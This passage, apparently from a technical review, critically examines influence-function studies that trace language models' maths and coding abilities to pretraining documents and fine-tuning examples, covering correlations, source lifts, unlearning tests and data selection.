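| Linear equations | 35B | 34 of 190 | 0.95 |
| Facts | 7B | 5 of 780 | 0.63 |
| Facts | 35B | 0 of 780 | below the threshold |

The evidence is strong for slopes, moderate for arithmetic and weak for linear equations. Ruis and colleagues concede in an appendix that the correlations between linear equations are mainly due to more superficial things than procedural knowledge, and they link this to the model's less reliable performance on that task. In the main text, they claim the pattern for only three of the four combinations of task and model, excluding linear equations.

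Even for slopes, the threshold is a little low. It was 0.30 for the 35B model, but two of that model's control questions, neither of which required reasoning, had a correlation of 0.35. One asked for a slope that the prompt had just given, and the other asked for the number of bananas on a tree. Their answers looked quite different, and the correlation came mostly from documents that made both answers less likely, so a high correlation need not mean that two questions benefit from the same documents.

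### The part played by formatting

The layout of the answers affects the correlation between questions. Two slope questions for the 35B model, one with the points (94, 62) and (95, 19) and the other with (90, 20) and (94, 64), had a correlation of 0.89. The model answered both with the same words and steps, and only the numbers differed. Two slope questions for the 7B model both had the answer −22 and used the same formula, but one answer had fewer line breaks, and their correlation was 0.55. Among the factual questions, the highest correlation, 0.63, was between the questions about the chemical symbol for gold and the common name for a housefly larva. These have little in common except that both answers are one short sentence ending in a word in quotation marks.

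For arithmetic, shared numbers may add to the effect. The questions (5 − 3) × 12 and (4 − 2) × 15 had a correlation of 0.94, and the bracket equals 2 in both. The correlation was 0.49 for (5 + 6) × 10 and (6 + 10) × 6, which also follow the same procedure but have brackets equal to 11 and 16.

Ruis and colleagues conclude that procedure and formatting both drive the correlations, and that the correlations are highest when the two coincide. They attribute most of the effect to procedure, but the controls support this only in part. The controls match the maths questions in topic and numbers but do not call for several lines of worked steps, so they cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the model's usual layout. In one control answer, the 7B model stated the procedure in words, explaining that a slope is the change in y divided by the change in x, yet the question's average correlation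 with the real slope questions was only 0.05. A better test would vary either the method or the layout while keeping the other fixed.

The two models also ranked the documents very differently. Across the slope questions given to both, the correlation between their scores averaged 0.03. The highest correlation on any of the 36 shared questions was 0.19, for the capital of Belgium, which both models answered identically. If any model can learn a procedure from slope documents, one might expect more agreement. Either each model learns it from different documents, or most of the variation in the scores is particular to the model. Lee and colleagues found that rankings were specific to one training run, and these seem to be just as specific to one model.

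### What a slope document contributes

Ruis and colleagues also read the highest-ranked documents, because the correlations show that questions share influential documents but not what those documents contain. They first divided each score by the size of the document's gradient, which other researchers had found to reduce noise, so this ranking differs somewhat from the one used for the correlations.

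One of the influential documents contains a short JavaScript function that takes the coordinates of two points and returns the equation of the line through them. If the two x-coordinates are equal, it returns the equation of a vertical line. Otherwise, it calculates

m = (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁)

and then b = y₁ − m·x₁, the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and returns an equation of the form y = mx + b.

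For the question about the points (94, 62) and (95, 19), the 35B model first wrote that the slope is the change in y divided by the change in x. It then substituted the numbers to get (19 − 62) / (95 − 94), simplified this to −43/1, and gave the answer −43. The function uses the same rule with the points in the same order, so training on it could plausibly make the model more likely to write the substitution step. But the function contains none of the question's numbers, so the model must have learned elsewhere that 19 − 62 is −43.

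Another influential document is a multiple-choice question with four candidate formulas for the slope, followed by the correct one. Documents that give the procedure for calculating the slope, in code or in mathematical notation, appeared in the 7B model's top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions, 38 times in total. They appeared in the 35B model's top 100 for all 20 questions, 51 times in total. Ruis and colleagues identified 20 such documents by hand, 7 with code and 13 with equations. Eighteen of them appeared in the 7B model's top 100s but only eight in the 35B model's, so the 35B model's 51 appearances come from the same eight documents recurring across questions.

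One would expect procedural knowledge to recur like this. But the 51 appearances fill less than 3% of the 2,000 places in the top-100 lists for 20 questions. To find out what the other documents contained, Ruis and colleagues had a larger model, Command R+, label the top 500 documents for each question. For arithmetic, two of the most frequent labels were similar operations on other numbers and code that contains arithmetic. For the 7B model's slope questions, Command R+ applied the label for code that calculates a slope between two points 1,633 times and the matching label for mathematics 2,490 times, which suggests that the search by hand missed many such documents.

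These labels are rough. Command R+ applied "other types of maths" 10,787 times to the 7B model's slope questions, although there were only 10,000 question-document pairs to label. Ruis and colleagues also dropped a label for worked reasoning because Command R+ gave it to almost every document. Still, the labels for linear equations fit the weak correlations on that task. By far the most common label, with 13,434 uses, was for mathematics with linear equations that the document leaves unsolved. The label for mathematics that solves an equation of the kind in the questions had 2,415 uses. Documents with unsolved equations may make a model better at writing equations, but they do not show how to solve them.

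### Where the answers rank

If the models retrieved their answers, documents containing those answers should rank among the most influential. Ruis and colleagues searched the top 500 documents for each question (0.01% of the sample) with keywords and with Command R+, then checked the hits by hand. For the maths questions, they counted an answer as present even if the calculation was written in words, its terms were in a different order, or its steps were in separate documents. For (7 − 4) × 7, one document with 7 − 4 = 3 and another with 3 × 7 = 21 would together have counted.

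For the 7B model, they found the answer for 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the maths questions. For the 35B model, they found it for 30% of the factual questions and none of the maths questions. They also report finding only two maths answers, which would be 5% of 40 questions rather than 7.4%, and they do not explain the difference, but the gap between factual and maths questions is wide with either figure. The 35B model's factual figure is probably lower because it was asked more obscure questions, such as what year the Beinecke Library opened.

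When the 7B model named the tallest mountain in the world and gave its height, the most influential document was a trivia list that contained the question and its answer. The documents ranked 4, 6 and 7 also contained the answer. For the arithmetic question (5 − 3) × 12, the second-ranked document was a set of exercises on the order of operations. One of its solutions happens to include a step of the calculation, replacing (5 − 3) with 2, but this cannot explain why the document ranked in the top 10 for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions. The trivia list ranked in the top 10 for only 4 of the 40 factual questions, although it answers at least two of them.

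### Whether the decisive documents were missing

The sample of 2.5 billion tokens is a small part of what the models read, which leaves room for the opposite conclusion. The models may depend on rare documents containing the answers, none of which happened to be in the sample, in which case the slope functions and exercises would only be the best of an uninfluential lot. Ruis and colleagues raise this objection themselves and call it the less likely explanation. They reply that

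- the top documents are clearly relevant, and many answers are in the sample but do not rank high,
- the scores for questions of the same type correlate,
- these patterns do not appear for the controls.

They add that a model would hardly need rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers.

Ruis and colleagues searched a random part of the sample and found the results of single steps outside the top 500 for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions. They found only one more complete answer for the 7B model and none for the 35B model. That answer was spread over two documents, which ranked 896,542nd and 4,997,351st out of 5 million. One case is not enough to show that complete answers generally rank low when they are in the sample.

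There is more evidence about the results of single steps. For the 7B model, 9 of the 43 documents containing the result of a step ranked in the top 0.02%, compared with 35 of the 73 documents containing the answer to a factual question. For the 35B model, the figures were 4 of 7 and 15 of 17. These shares are probably too high for both kinds of question, because the search was more thorough at the top of the rankings. They still suggest that the results of steps matter less than factual answers, but that the gap is smaller than the one between 7.4% and 55%.

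For slopes, counting the possible questions gives a better argument against retrieval. If all coordinates are between 1 and 99, there are about 96 million possible questions, and no corpus is likely to contain worked answers to most of them. A model that gets at least 80% of such questions right must be applying some rule. However, there are fewer than 10,000 possible subtractions between these coordinates, so a model could have memorised many of them.

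### How much a single document matters

The sizes of the influence scores also support the idea that the models use a general method for maths. Per nat of the model's answer, documents usually had less influence on maths answers than on factual ones, and that influence varied less from question to question. Both differences were larger for the 35B model. Ruis and colleagues infer that the models rely less on any one document when they reason, and that whether a sample includes the influential documents depends more on chance for factual questions.

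Length may explain part of this. The gradient of an answer is the sum of the gradients of its tokens, which partly cancel when they point in different directions. Ruis and colleagues divide an answer's influence scores by its number of nats, but the scores may grow more slowly than that number as answers get longer. Worked solutions are long, while most of the factual answers they print are one or two sentences. The controls also had higher and more variable scores than the maths questions, as one would expect if reasoning were the cause, but many control answers are short too. A comparison with long answers that involve no reasoning would better separate the effect of reasoning from that of length.

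For the 35B model, influence was slightly more concentrated in the top documents for maths questions than for factual ones. This was unexpected, because influence should be spread more evenly for maths if reasoning draws on a broad set of documents. Near the top of each ranking, the influence score falls roughly as a power of the rank. Among correctly answered questions, the average exponent was −0.36 for maths and −0.32 for facts. With these exponents, the top document has about 5.2 times the influence of the hundredth for a maths question and 4.4 times for a factual one. For the 7B model, the difference was smaller and disappeared when wrong answers were included.

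Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times before memorising it, which would spread the influence across many documents. Much of the training data is also web pages and news, which contain more text relevant to facts than to maths. Noise could also explain the difference in concentration. The maths question with the steepest fall in influence asked for the slope through (41, 23) and (18, 92), and its top-ranked document was a page about a lunar eclipse over Kiribati in 1946. This ranking could well be one of the approximation errors that Li and colleagues describe. Ruis and colleagues noticed seemingly irrelevant documents more often for the 35B model than for the 7B model, though noise should affect factual questions as well. The difference in concentration is too small to be strong evidence for either explanation.

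### The frequency account

Another line of research explains mathematical performance by how often the material appears in a model's training data. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested models on arithmetic, unit conversion and similar tasks. The models had been pretrained on the Pile, a large collection of text, so the researchers could count how often the terms in each question occurred there. Accuracy was consistently higher for common terms, and in some cases it was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of terms than for the least common tenth. Ruis and colleagues cite later studies, including *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) and *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2024), as also finding that reasoning depends on how often similar problems occur in the training data.

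Someone who has mastered long multiplication does not fail at it because a number is unfamiliar, so a 70-point gap is hard to reconcile with a general method. However, the evidence is correlational, and common numbers probably also tend to be smaller or rounder, which would make the questions easier regardless of how often the numbers appear in the training data.

Both accounts can be right about different parts of the same answer. A model might learn the slope rule from documents like the JavaScript function and recall each subtraction because it appeared often in the training data. The influence rankings provide little evidence about how the model does the subtractions. Ruis and colleagues observe that the particular numbers in an answer hardly affect the correlations, and suggest that the attention layers, which they treated as fixed, may determine those numbers. If so, the scores mainly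 reflect the text around the numbers, which contains the procedure, and would miss much of any memorised arithmetic.

Memorising very common sums could also produce some of the results that look like a general method. If 3 × 7 = 21 occurs in thousands of documents, each one has very little influence, and the top 500 may include none of them. Similarly, no copy of Tolstoy's opening line scored high. But the line still appeared in the top documents, as did the height of Everest, which is also common knowledge. Frequency alone therefore does not keep an answer out of the top documents, though simple sums may be far more common than either example.

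Ruis and colleagues kept only tasks that the models could do reliably, which limits what the influence study can show about frequency, because they had little chance to observe a model failing on rare numbers. They claim that a model can, in principle, produce its working by combining information from documents that share a procedure. The slope questions support this claim well, the arithmetic questions less firmly, and the linear equations hardly at all. Ruis and colleagues do not claim that reasoning is robust or independent of the statistics of the training data, and they accept that a model can retrieve answers that appear often enough in its training data through contamination.

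## Which kinds of source carry the influence

A JavaScript function that calculates slopes can rank high for slope questions, but this doesn't show that code in general helps a model with mathematics. Most code documents never come near the top of a ranking, so to test whether mathematical ability comes from code, researchers have to combine the scores of all code documents.

Combining scores also makes them more reliable, which is useful because rankings of single documents hardly agree between training runs. If the errors in the scores are random, averaging 10,000 scores reduces the error to a hundredth of its size. Averaging does not reduce errors shared by every document of a kind. For example, a method that leaves out the attention layers underrates text that mainly trains those layers, no matter how many texts are averaged.

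### From document scores to group scores

The researcher first labels every document in the sample, preferably before looking at the ranking, so that the results cannot affect the choice of categories. The corpus usually comes with source labels, such as Wikipedia or StackExchange, but labeling the content requires a classifier, which makes mistakes.

The simplest measure is lift, a source's share of the highest- or lowest-scored documents divided by its share of the corpus. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sampled documents are code, and code accounts for 20 of the 100 highest-scored documents and 20 of the 100 lowest-scored. Code is then 10% of the corpus and 20% of each tail, so its lift is 2 in both. If the 20 high-scored code documents each score +5, the 20 low-scored ones each score −5, and the other 60 score zero, the scores add up to zero, and influence analysis would predict that removing all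 the code leaves the answer exactly as likely as before.

Suppose the sample also contains 100 textbook pages, each with a score of +1. None of them ranks in the top 100, but their scores add up to 100.

| Source | Lift in the top 100 | Lift in the bottom 100 | Signed mean | Mean size, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Textbook pages | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 |

Lift shows which sources have documents with unusually large effects. The signed mean shows what a typical document adds, and the signed sum predicts what the model would lose without the source. A small source can have the highest mean and still contribute little in total.

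Summing the scores is only accurate if documents act independently. If two documents teach the same rule, removing either one may barely affect the model's performance while removing both hurts it a lot, so adding their two small scores underestimates their combined effect. This is especially likely within groups because their documents are similar.

Lift also depends on the length of the list. If a source makes up 1% of the corpus, a random list of 50 documents would contain half a document from it on average, so two or three would already give a lift of 4 or 6. In a ranking of 5 million documents, the top 500,000 are a tenth of the total, so no source can have a lift above 10, even if all its documents are on the list.

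### Code at both ends of the ranking

Ruis and colleagues counted the sources of the 50, 500, 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 documents at the top and bottom of their influence rankings and compared the counts with the pretraining mixture. For factual questions, the most influential sources included Wikipedia and trivia. For maths questions, they were mathematics, StackExchange, scientific preprints and code. StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, appeared near the top about ten times as often as expected from its share of the corpus. Other code sources appeared about twice as often as expected, on every list from 50 to 50,000 documents. The lists of the most negative documents showed similar patterns.

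Ruis and colleagues take this as evidence that code is important for mathematical reasoning. The counts suggest that code documents are more likely than most to have a large effect on a maths answer, but they don't show whether the net effect is beneficial, because code is also overrepresented among the harmful documents.

A source can have a high lift at both ends of the ranking just because its scores are more extreme. Near the top of the larger model's maths rankings, scores fall roughly as the rank to the power −0.36. Under that pattern, a source would have a lift of 2 if its scores were all about 1.3 times as large as those of other documents, since 2 to the power 0.36 is 1.28. A lift of 10 would require scores about 2.3 times as large. The lift would also be the same on short and long lists, as it roughly was for the code sources.

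Ruis and colleagues divided each score by the size of the document's gradient before counting, so a score depends only on the gradient's direction, and large gradients cannot explain the more extreme scores. Code documents seem to change the parameters that matter for maths answers more than other documents do, sometimes helpfully and sometimes harmfully. Ruis and colleagues leave open which kinds of code help, which hurt, and what properties make the difference.

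It is also unclear how much of the effect is due to code. Ruis and colleagues count StackExchange among the code sources, and it has by far the higher lift. But StackExchange answers usually explain something in prose, with or without code, and some of the network's sites are about mathematics. A worked answer to an algebra question could help with linear equations without containing any code. Comparing StackExchange posts with and without code on similar subjects would help show how much the code contributes.

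A few documents recur across the 20 slope questions, so the shorter lists for those questions are far from 20 independent samples of the corpus. The evidence is therefore narrower than it looks from the number of questions.

### Dividing a web corpus into 576 groups

Matlin and colleagues group documents by content instead of source, and average the scores of whole groups instead of counting documents in the tails. They studied OLMo3-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model. Its public pretraining corpus, Dolma3, contains 6 trillion tokens, or about 1.26 billion documents once repeats are removed. The WebOrganizer classifiers assign each web page one of 24 topics, such as Software Development, and one of 24 formats, such as Tutorial. Each of the 576 combinations of topic and format is a group.

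They took 10,000 documents from each group, or the whole group if it was smaller, and scored them with TrackStar. Unlike Ruis and colleagues, they included the attention layers, but they compressed the gradient of each weight matrix to only 256 numbers. The project took the equivalent of about 37,000 hours on a single H200 GPU.

For each benchmark, they calculated the mean score s̄ₖ of every group k and standardised it:

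zₖ = (s̄ₖ − m) / σ,

where m is the average of the 576 group means and σ is their standard deviation. Matlin and colleagues call groups with a positive z supportive. Strictly speaking, a positive z means only that a group is more helpful than the average group, so a group with a slightly negative z could still help.

Because the groups have equal samples, the results measure the value of a typical document, not a group's total contribution. The corpus has about 44 million documents of academic writing on science and technology, and 816 of travel documentation. If their mean scores were the same, the first group would contribute about 54,000 times as much as the second.

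The study uses four multiple-choice benchmarks. ARC-Challenge, with 1,172 science questions, represents reasoning in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), and the STEM part of the exam collection MMLU represents knowledge of those fields. SocialIQA, which is about everyday social situations, represents social reasoning, and the social-science part of MMLU represents social knowledge. The study traces the likelihood of the correct answer without any working, so the scores cannot show which documents help a model carry out the steps of a calculation.

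The biggest limitation for maths and code is that the groups leave out collections of both. WebOrganizer is designed for web pages, so Matlin and colleagues did not use it on Stack-Edu, a code collection that makes up 7% of the corpus, or on FineMath, a mathematics collection that makes up 2.6%. They also left out Wikipedia and scientific preprints. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a later training stage with 100 billion tokens chosen to improve code, mathematics and general knowledge, which the scores do not cover either. If OLMo3-7B learned much of its mathematics from these sources, the study could not detect it.

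### Which groups support STEM questions

Documentation was the most helpful format for both STEM benchmarks, with an average z of +1.97 for ARC-Challenge and +2.29 for MMLU STEM. WebOrganizer includes technical writing, instructions for programming interfaces and source code in this format. Academic writing was also above average for both, at +0.66 and +0.57, and news articles were below average, at −0.63 and −0.75. For MMLU STEM, legal notices scored +1.24, which suggests that the scores depend on something other than scientific content.

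The highest-scoring groups suggest the same:

| Rank | ARC-Challenge | MMLU STEM | MMLU Social Sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Industrial documentation | Industrial documentation | Industrial documentation |
| 2 | Health documentation | Industrial legal notices | Health documentation |
| 3 | Fashion and beauty documentation | Health documentation | Politics documentation |
| 4 | Science and technology documentation | Politics documentation | Industrial legal notices |
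| 5 | Health academic writing | Science and technology legal notices | Health legal notices |

Of the 20 highest-scoring groups for MMLU STEM, 17 are also in the top 20 for MMLU Social Sciences, but only 14 are in the top 20 for ARC-Challenge. Much of the pattern therefore seems to reflect features that exam questions share across subjects, perhaps their formal language. Some groups are also small, which makes their averages less reliable. For example, fashion and beauty documentation, which ranks third for ARC-Challenge, has only 1,065 documents.

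These results offer little support for the idea that STEM ability comes from code. Documentation about software development is presumably the group with the most source code, and it is one of the largest groups in the corpus, but it is not among the top 20 for either STEM benchmark. Software development as a topic had a z 0.63 higher for MMLU STEM than for MMLU Social Sciences, and 0.56 higher for ARC-Challenge than for SocialIQA. But a topic can be more helpful for one benchmark than for another without being particularly helpful for either. Travel had an even higher z for ARC-Challenge relative to SocialIQA, with a difference of 0.67.

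Matlin and colleagues conclude that social and STEM reasoning draw on different regions of the corpus. The 576 scores for SocialIQA had a correlation of at most 0.22 with those for any other benchmark, while the other three benchmarks had correlations of 0.53 to 0.86 with one another. (They also give 0.76 as the lower end of this range, but that does not fit the averages they report.)

A single group accounts for much of the contrast. The classifiers labelled it as customer support about literature, though it consists of short questions and answers like those in book clubs. Its standardised score (z) was 16.0 for SocialIQA and −5.75 for MMLU STEM. The squares of the 576 standardised scores for SocialIQA add up to 576, and 16² is 256, so this group accounts for 44% of the variation in them. Without it, the correlation between the two benchmarks would be at least 0.3. That is still well below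 0.53, so the difference is real but smaller than the published correlations suggest.

Matlin and colleagues also calculated separate scores for questions that the model answered correctly and incorrectly. For ARC-Challenge, the same group had a z of −0.8 on the correctly answered questions and −6.8 on the others. Both scores are negative, which is easy to miss when comparing them. Presumably because of this difference, Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, suggests that text rich in dialogue may contribute to reasoning beyond social situations. The difference is weak evidence that the group helps with science questions, since the group was only less harmful where the model succeeded.

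### Testing the groups by unlearning

Matlin and colleagues tested whether high-scoring documents matter by making the model unlearn some of them. They trained a small LoRA adapter to raise the loss on a set of documents while keeping the loss low on a broad sample of others. They stopped once the loss on the first set reached the original model's loss on shuffled versions of the same documents.

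For every topic and benchmark, the researchers compared two sets of 200 documents from that topic, one with the highest scores for the benchmark and one chosen at random. If the scores identify the documents that matter, unlearning the high-scoring set should lower the benchmark result more than unlearning the random set. The 24 topics, with three runs each, gave 72 comparisons per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Accuracy before unlearning | Extra loss from unlearning high-scoring documents (median, percentage points) | 95% interval |
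|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 80.3% | 1.60 | 1.30 to 2.20 |
| MMLU STEM | 59.7% | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 75.2% | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.4% | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

For SocialIQA, unlearning the high-scoring documents did more damage than unlearning random ones. For MMLU STEM, the extra damage was about six questions out of 3,018, and it was significant in only one of two tests (p = 0.028 and p = 0.227). For ARC-Challenge, unlearning the high-scoring documents did slightly less damage than unlearning random ones, by about three questions out of 1,172. Matlin and colleagues write on the study's project page that unlearning the flagged regions damages the matching benchmark more than random controls do, but their measurements clearly support this only for SocialIQA.

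Larger sets of documents did not show more clearly which sources matter for STEM. When Matlin and colleagues had the model unlearn 2,000 documents from one topic at a time, religion caused the largest drop on MMLU STEM, 1.3 points. Unlearning software development documents did some of the least damage on average across the four benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, unlearning 2,000 random documents from the whole corpus did more damage than unlearning documents from most single topics. A model is unlikely to learn its science from religious web pages, so these drops probably come mostly from the unlearning procedure itself.

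The tests also do not cover the clearest STEM result, the high scores for documentation. Matlin and colleagues selected documents for unlearning by topic rather than format, so nobody yet knows whether unlearning documentation would harm the STEM benchmarks more than unlearning news articles.

Even a large drop would not show that the model had learned a skill from the unlearned documents. Retraining the model without 200 of its 1.26 billion documents would probably make no measurable difference. Unlearning has a much stronger effect because it disrupts whatever the model uses to predict those documents, including skills it learned elsewhere. The SocialIQA result is therefore evidence that the benchmark and the high-scoring documents depend on some of the same abilities. To find out where a model gets an ability, researchers need to change what it trains on, as in experiments that add or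 remove code.

### Evidence on coding

These studies provide less pretraining evidence about coding than about maths, because none of their source counts concerns the ability to write programs. Ruis and colleagues found that code influenced maths answers, and none of the four benchmarks that Matlin and colleagues compare requires writing a program. Grosse and colleagues did trace a few unfinished programs to pretraining text, but they read individual passages and did not compare sources.

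To study coding, it would be more useful to compare kinds of text that could teach different things, such as finished programs, programming exercises, tutorials and mathematical descriptions of algorithms, than to count all code as one source. Almost any Python file can make a Python answer more likely by teaching the model where to put colons and brackets, so a high lift for code as a whole would be unsurprising and would not tell us much. A study could also pose each problem in two programming languages and look for documents that help with both. Such documents are more likely to teach the algorithm than the syntax, as the Java binary search that ranked high for a Python query may have done.

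## Maths and coding examples in fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough for researchers to score every example, rather than a sample that might miss the most influential ones. They can also change the data and retrain the model. The pretraining studies are limited in both respects because they deal with a billion web pages instead of 17,000 worked solutions.

A model already has much of its mathematical and programming ability before fine-tuning begins. Training on a few hundred worked solutions can be enough to bring out complex reasoning, even though those solutions cannot contain all the mathematics the model then uses. Influence scores for fine-tuning data therefore show which examples bring out or redirect an ability, but they reveal much less about where the model acquired it.

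### Maths examples that help coding, and the reverse

Kou and colleagues ran two experiments with a method they call Infra. In the first, they fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Base on 100,000 maths examples from MetaMathQA and 75,000 coding tasks from OSS-Instruct. MetaMathQA consists of reworded training problems from GSM8K and MATH, with answers of about 100 tokens written by GPT-3.5-Turbo. They then traced the model's correct answers on GSM8K and MBPP test problems back to the training data.

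The second experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on Bespoke-Stratos-17k, a dataset of maths and coding problems with long chains of thought (the written steps before an answer) generated by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It also used harder benchmarks: AIME, MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench.

In both experiments, the most influential examples for maths were mostly maths, and the most influential for coding were mostly code. But examples from the other subject also scored well. In the first experiment, many code examples scored 15 to 20 for maths, higher than the 0 to 10 one might have expected. Kou and colleagues conclude that code can help maths and maths can help code. However, they focus on examples with positive scores, and in pretraining data, code was overrepresented among both harmful and helpful documents. The experiments therefore show that some code examples help with maths,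 but not whether all the code in the dataset helps overall.

In the first experiment, the maths examples that helped most with MBPP's coding problems were those that introduce an unknown x. Problems from MATH, which use formal notation, helped more than the conversational ones from GSM8K. MATH problems have difficulty levels from 1 to 5, and those at levels 4 and 5 had a higher average influence on both GSM8K and MBPP than easier ones.

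In the second experiment, hard problems in both subjects helped maths most, and easy code problems helped coding most. Easy maths problems helped little with either subject. Kou and colleagues suggest that programming depends on syntax and structure as well as logic, and that simple programs teach the syntax more clearly while the maths examples supply the logic. Fine-tuning on easy code without any maths could test this.

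Length may explain part of the advantage of hard maths. Longer examples tend to have larger gradients, and the formula Kou and colleagues use does not correct for this. Hard problems usually have longer solutions, so they could score higher even if each token helped no more than in an easy problem. The result for easy code is harder to explain by length, which should favour hard programs.

A single example's position in these rankings is not very reliable. Kou and colleagues compared the ranking based on 100 traced answers with rankings based on fewer. With 50 answers, the correlation was 0.70 for maths and 0.60 for code, which they describe as stable. But if those 50 were among the 100, the overlap alone would produce a correlation of about 0.7, even if the rankings from different answers were unrelated. With 10 answers, the correlations were 0.52 and 0.51, above the roughly 0.3 that overlap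 would produce, so the rankings from different answers probably do have something in common. Averages over whole categories should be more reliable.

### Retraining with harder maths and easier code

Kou and colleagues tested their findings by changing the data. They replaced easy maths problems in Bespoke-Stratos-17k with harder ones, and hard coding problems with easier ones, keeping the total at 17,000. They also made a version with easier maths and harder code. They then fine-tuned models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on each version.

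| Model | Fine-tuning data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Original | 10.0% | 6.7% | 77.2% | 33.8% |
| 7B | Harder maths, easier code | 20.0% | 16.7% | 78.2% | 35.3% |
| 7B | Easier maths, harder code | 13.0% | 10.0% | 76.4% | 30.0% |
| 14B | Original | 20.0% | 13.3% | 84.4% | 45.3% |
| 14B | Harder maths, easier code | 23.0% | 23.3% | 84.4% | 45.5% |
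| 14B | Easier maths, harder code | 20.0% | 23.3% | 83.0% | 43.8% |

Harder maths and easier code examples doubled the 7B model's score on AIME 2024, but only from three correct answers out of 30 to six. Even if the model still solved the original three, a sign test on the three new ones would give p = 0.25. Over both years of AIME, it went from 5 out of 60 to 11, which is somewhat better evidence. Kou and colleagues give one score per setting with no error bars, so ordinary variation between training runs could still account for the difference.

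The opposite mixture, with easier maths and harder code, also did better than the original data on both AIME tests at 7B, by one problem on each. At 14B, it gained three problems on AIME 2025, as many as the recommended mixture. Based on the influence scores, this mixture should make the model worse at coding, and its easier maths should not make the model better at competition problems.

The coding results fit the prediction better. Of the 400 problems then in LiveCodeBench, the 7B model solved 135 with the original data, 141 with the recommended mixture and 120 with the opposite one. The 14B model solved 181, 182 and 175. The opposite mixture was worse at both sizes, but the recommended one was hardly better than the original. At 14B, the recommended mixture also added one solved problem on AIME 2024, three on AIME 2025 and none on MATH-500.

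The experiment changed the maths and the code together, so it cannot show which change made the difference. It also had no run that replaced problems with new ones of the same difficulty. The replacements were probably of similar quality to the originals, since they came from OpenThoughts-114k, a larger dataset with the same question sources and solutions by the same model. Still, the gains from the opposite mixture suggest that fresh problems might help on AIME whatever their difficulty. Harder maths problems also probably have longer solutions, so the recommended mixture may have contained more mathematical text.

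### Scoring sentences and tokens

An influence score can also be broken down within an example. To score a sentence, Kou and colleagues delete it, compute the example's influence again, and take the difference:

I(sentence) = I(example) − I(example without the sentence).

The difference includes the sentence's effect on the text after it. If a chain of thought refers back to a deleted sentence, the later text becomes harder to predict and its gradient changes too.

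Kou and colleagues used a language model to find five kinds of behaviour in the chains of thought. Two of them are verification (checking a result) and exploration, which they define as looking for another approach after reaching a correct answer. In their worked example, removing the exploration lowered the example's influence on both maths and coding by more than removing the verification did, although other researchers have dismissed exploration as overthinking. On average, backtracking from a failed approach was important for maths, and setting subgoals mattered more for programming.

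To check the result for exploration, the researchers had GPT-4o cut every exploration passage from Bespoke-Stratos-17k and fine-tuned the 7B model again. Its score fell from 77.2% to 73.8% on MATH-500, a loss of 17 problems, and from 33.8% to 32.0% on LiveCodeBench, a loss of seven. The MATH-500 drop is about 1.3 standard errors if the two results are treated as independent samples. The cuts also shortened the training examples, which gave the model less practice at writing long answers. Cutting the same amount of text elsewhere in the solutions would show whether the loss of exploration itself caused the drops.

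Token scores can be computed without deleting anything. An example's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients, so its influence score is the sum of its tokens' scores. In the earlier example with two parameters, document A had the gradient (2, 1) and an influence score of 2.5. If its first token contributed (2, 0) and its second (0, 1), their scores would be 0.5 and 2. A token's score measures what the model learns by predicting that token, but not the token's role as context for the words after it.

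In the 100 most influential examples, Kou and colleagues marked the 5% of tokens with the highest scores. In maths solutions, these were mostly connecting words, such as "Wait", "However", "Therefore" and "Alternatively". In coding solutions, they were mostly headings, the markers around blocks of code, and syntax such as function definitions. A model that can already predict the result of 101 × 100 learns little from that token, while the choice between "Therefore" and "Wait" is much less predictable and so produces a larger gradient. Calculations can therefore have low scores even when they are important to a solution.

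The opening words of a solution, such as "Okay, so I", often scored high as well. DeepSeek-R1 starts its solutions like this, so these words may score high partly because the fine-tuned model copies them, which makes its own traced answers more likely. But an opening can also affect accuracy. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that giving Olmo 3 and Qwen3 models the first tokens of the answer, before any reinforcement learning, recovered much of the improvement on MATH-500 that such training brings. A few words in the right style can apparently trigger reasoning that the model learned earlier.

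### Removing harmful examples

If influence scores identify harmful examples, removing those examples should improve the model. Humane, Cudrano and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning*, tested this on LIMO, a small, carefully chosen set of hard maths problems with long solutions. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the whole set and compared its answers on MATH-500 before and after fine-tuning. Some answers had changed from wrong to right and others from right to wrong.

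Humane and colleagues then computed each training example's influence on both groups of answers. A high score meant that the example made the model's answer more likely. They selected for removal the examples that most strongly supported the newly wrong answers and gave little support to the newly correct ones. They also required an example to rank consistently across problems, so that a few extreme scores would not determine the selection.

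They removed 10% of the data in this way and compared the result with those of three other methods that also removed 10%. One removed examples at random. Another, Mid-PPL, kept examples that the model predicted neither very well nor very badly. The third, RDS+, kept examples whose internal representations resembled those of the validation problems.

| Fine-tuning data for Llama-3-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | OlympiadBench | AMC 2023 |
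|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| All of LIMO | 77.2% | 6.9% | 8.1% |
| 90%, chosen at random | 78.4% | 8.7% | 10.9% |
| 90%, chosen by Mid-PPL | 80.5% | 8.0% | 7.8% |
| 90%, chosen by RDS+ | 80.2% | 8.8% | 8.1% |
| 90%, chosen by influence | 81.1% | 8.8% | 11.6% |

The influence-based selection did best or tied for best on these three benchmarks. But it led the next best method by 0.6 points on GSM8K, and removing examples at random also improved every score. There is no obvious reason why a random 10% of LIMO should be harmful, so that improvement roughly indicates how much results vary between runs. Humane and colleagues trained only once per setting and acknowledge that repeated runs are necessary. Two other influence-based rules, each using only one of the two groups of answers, also beat random removal on GSM8K but not on OlympiadBench.

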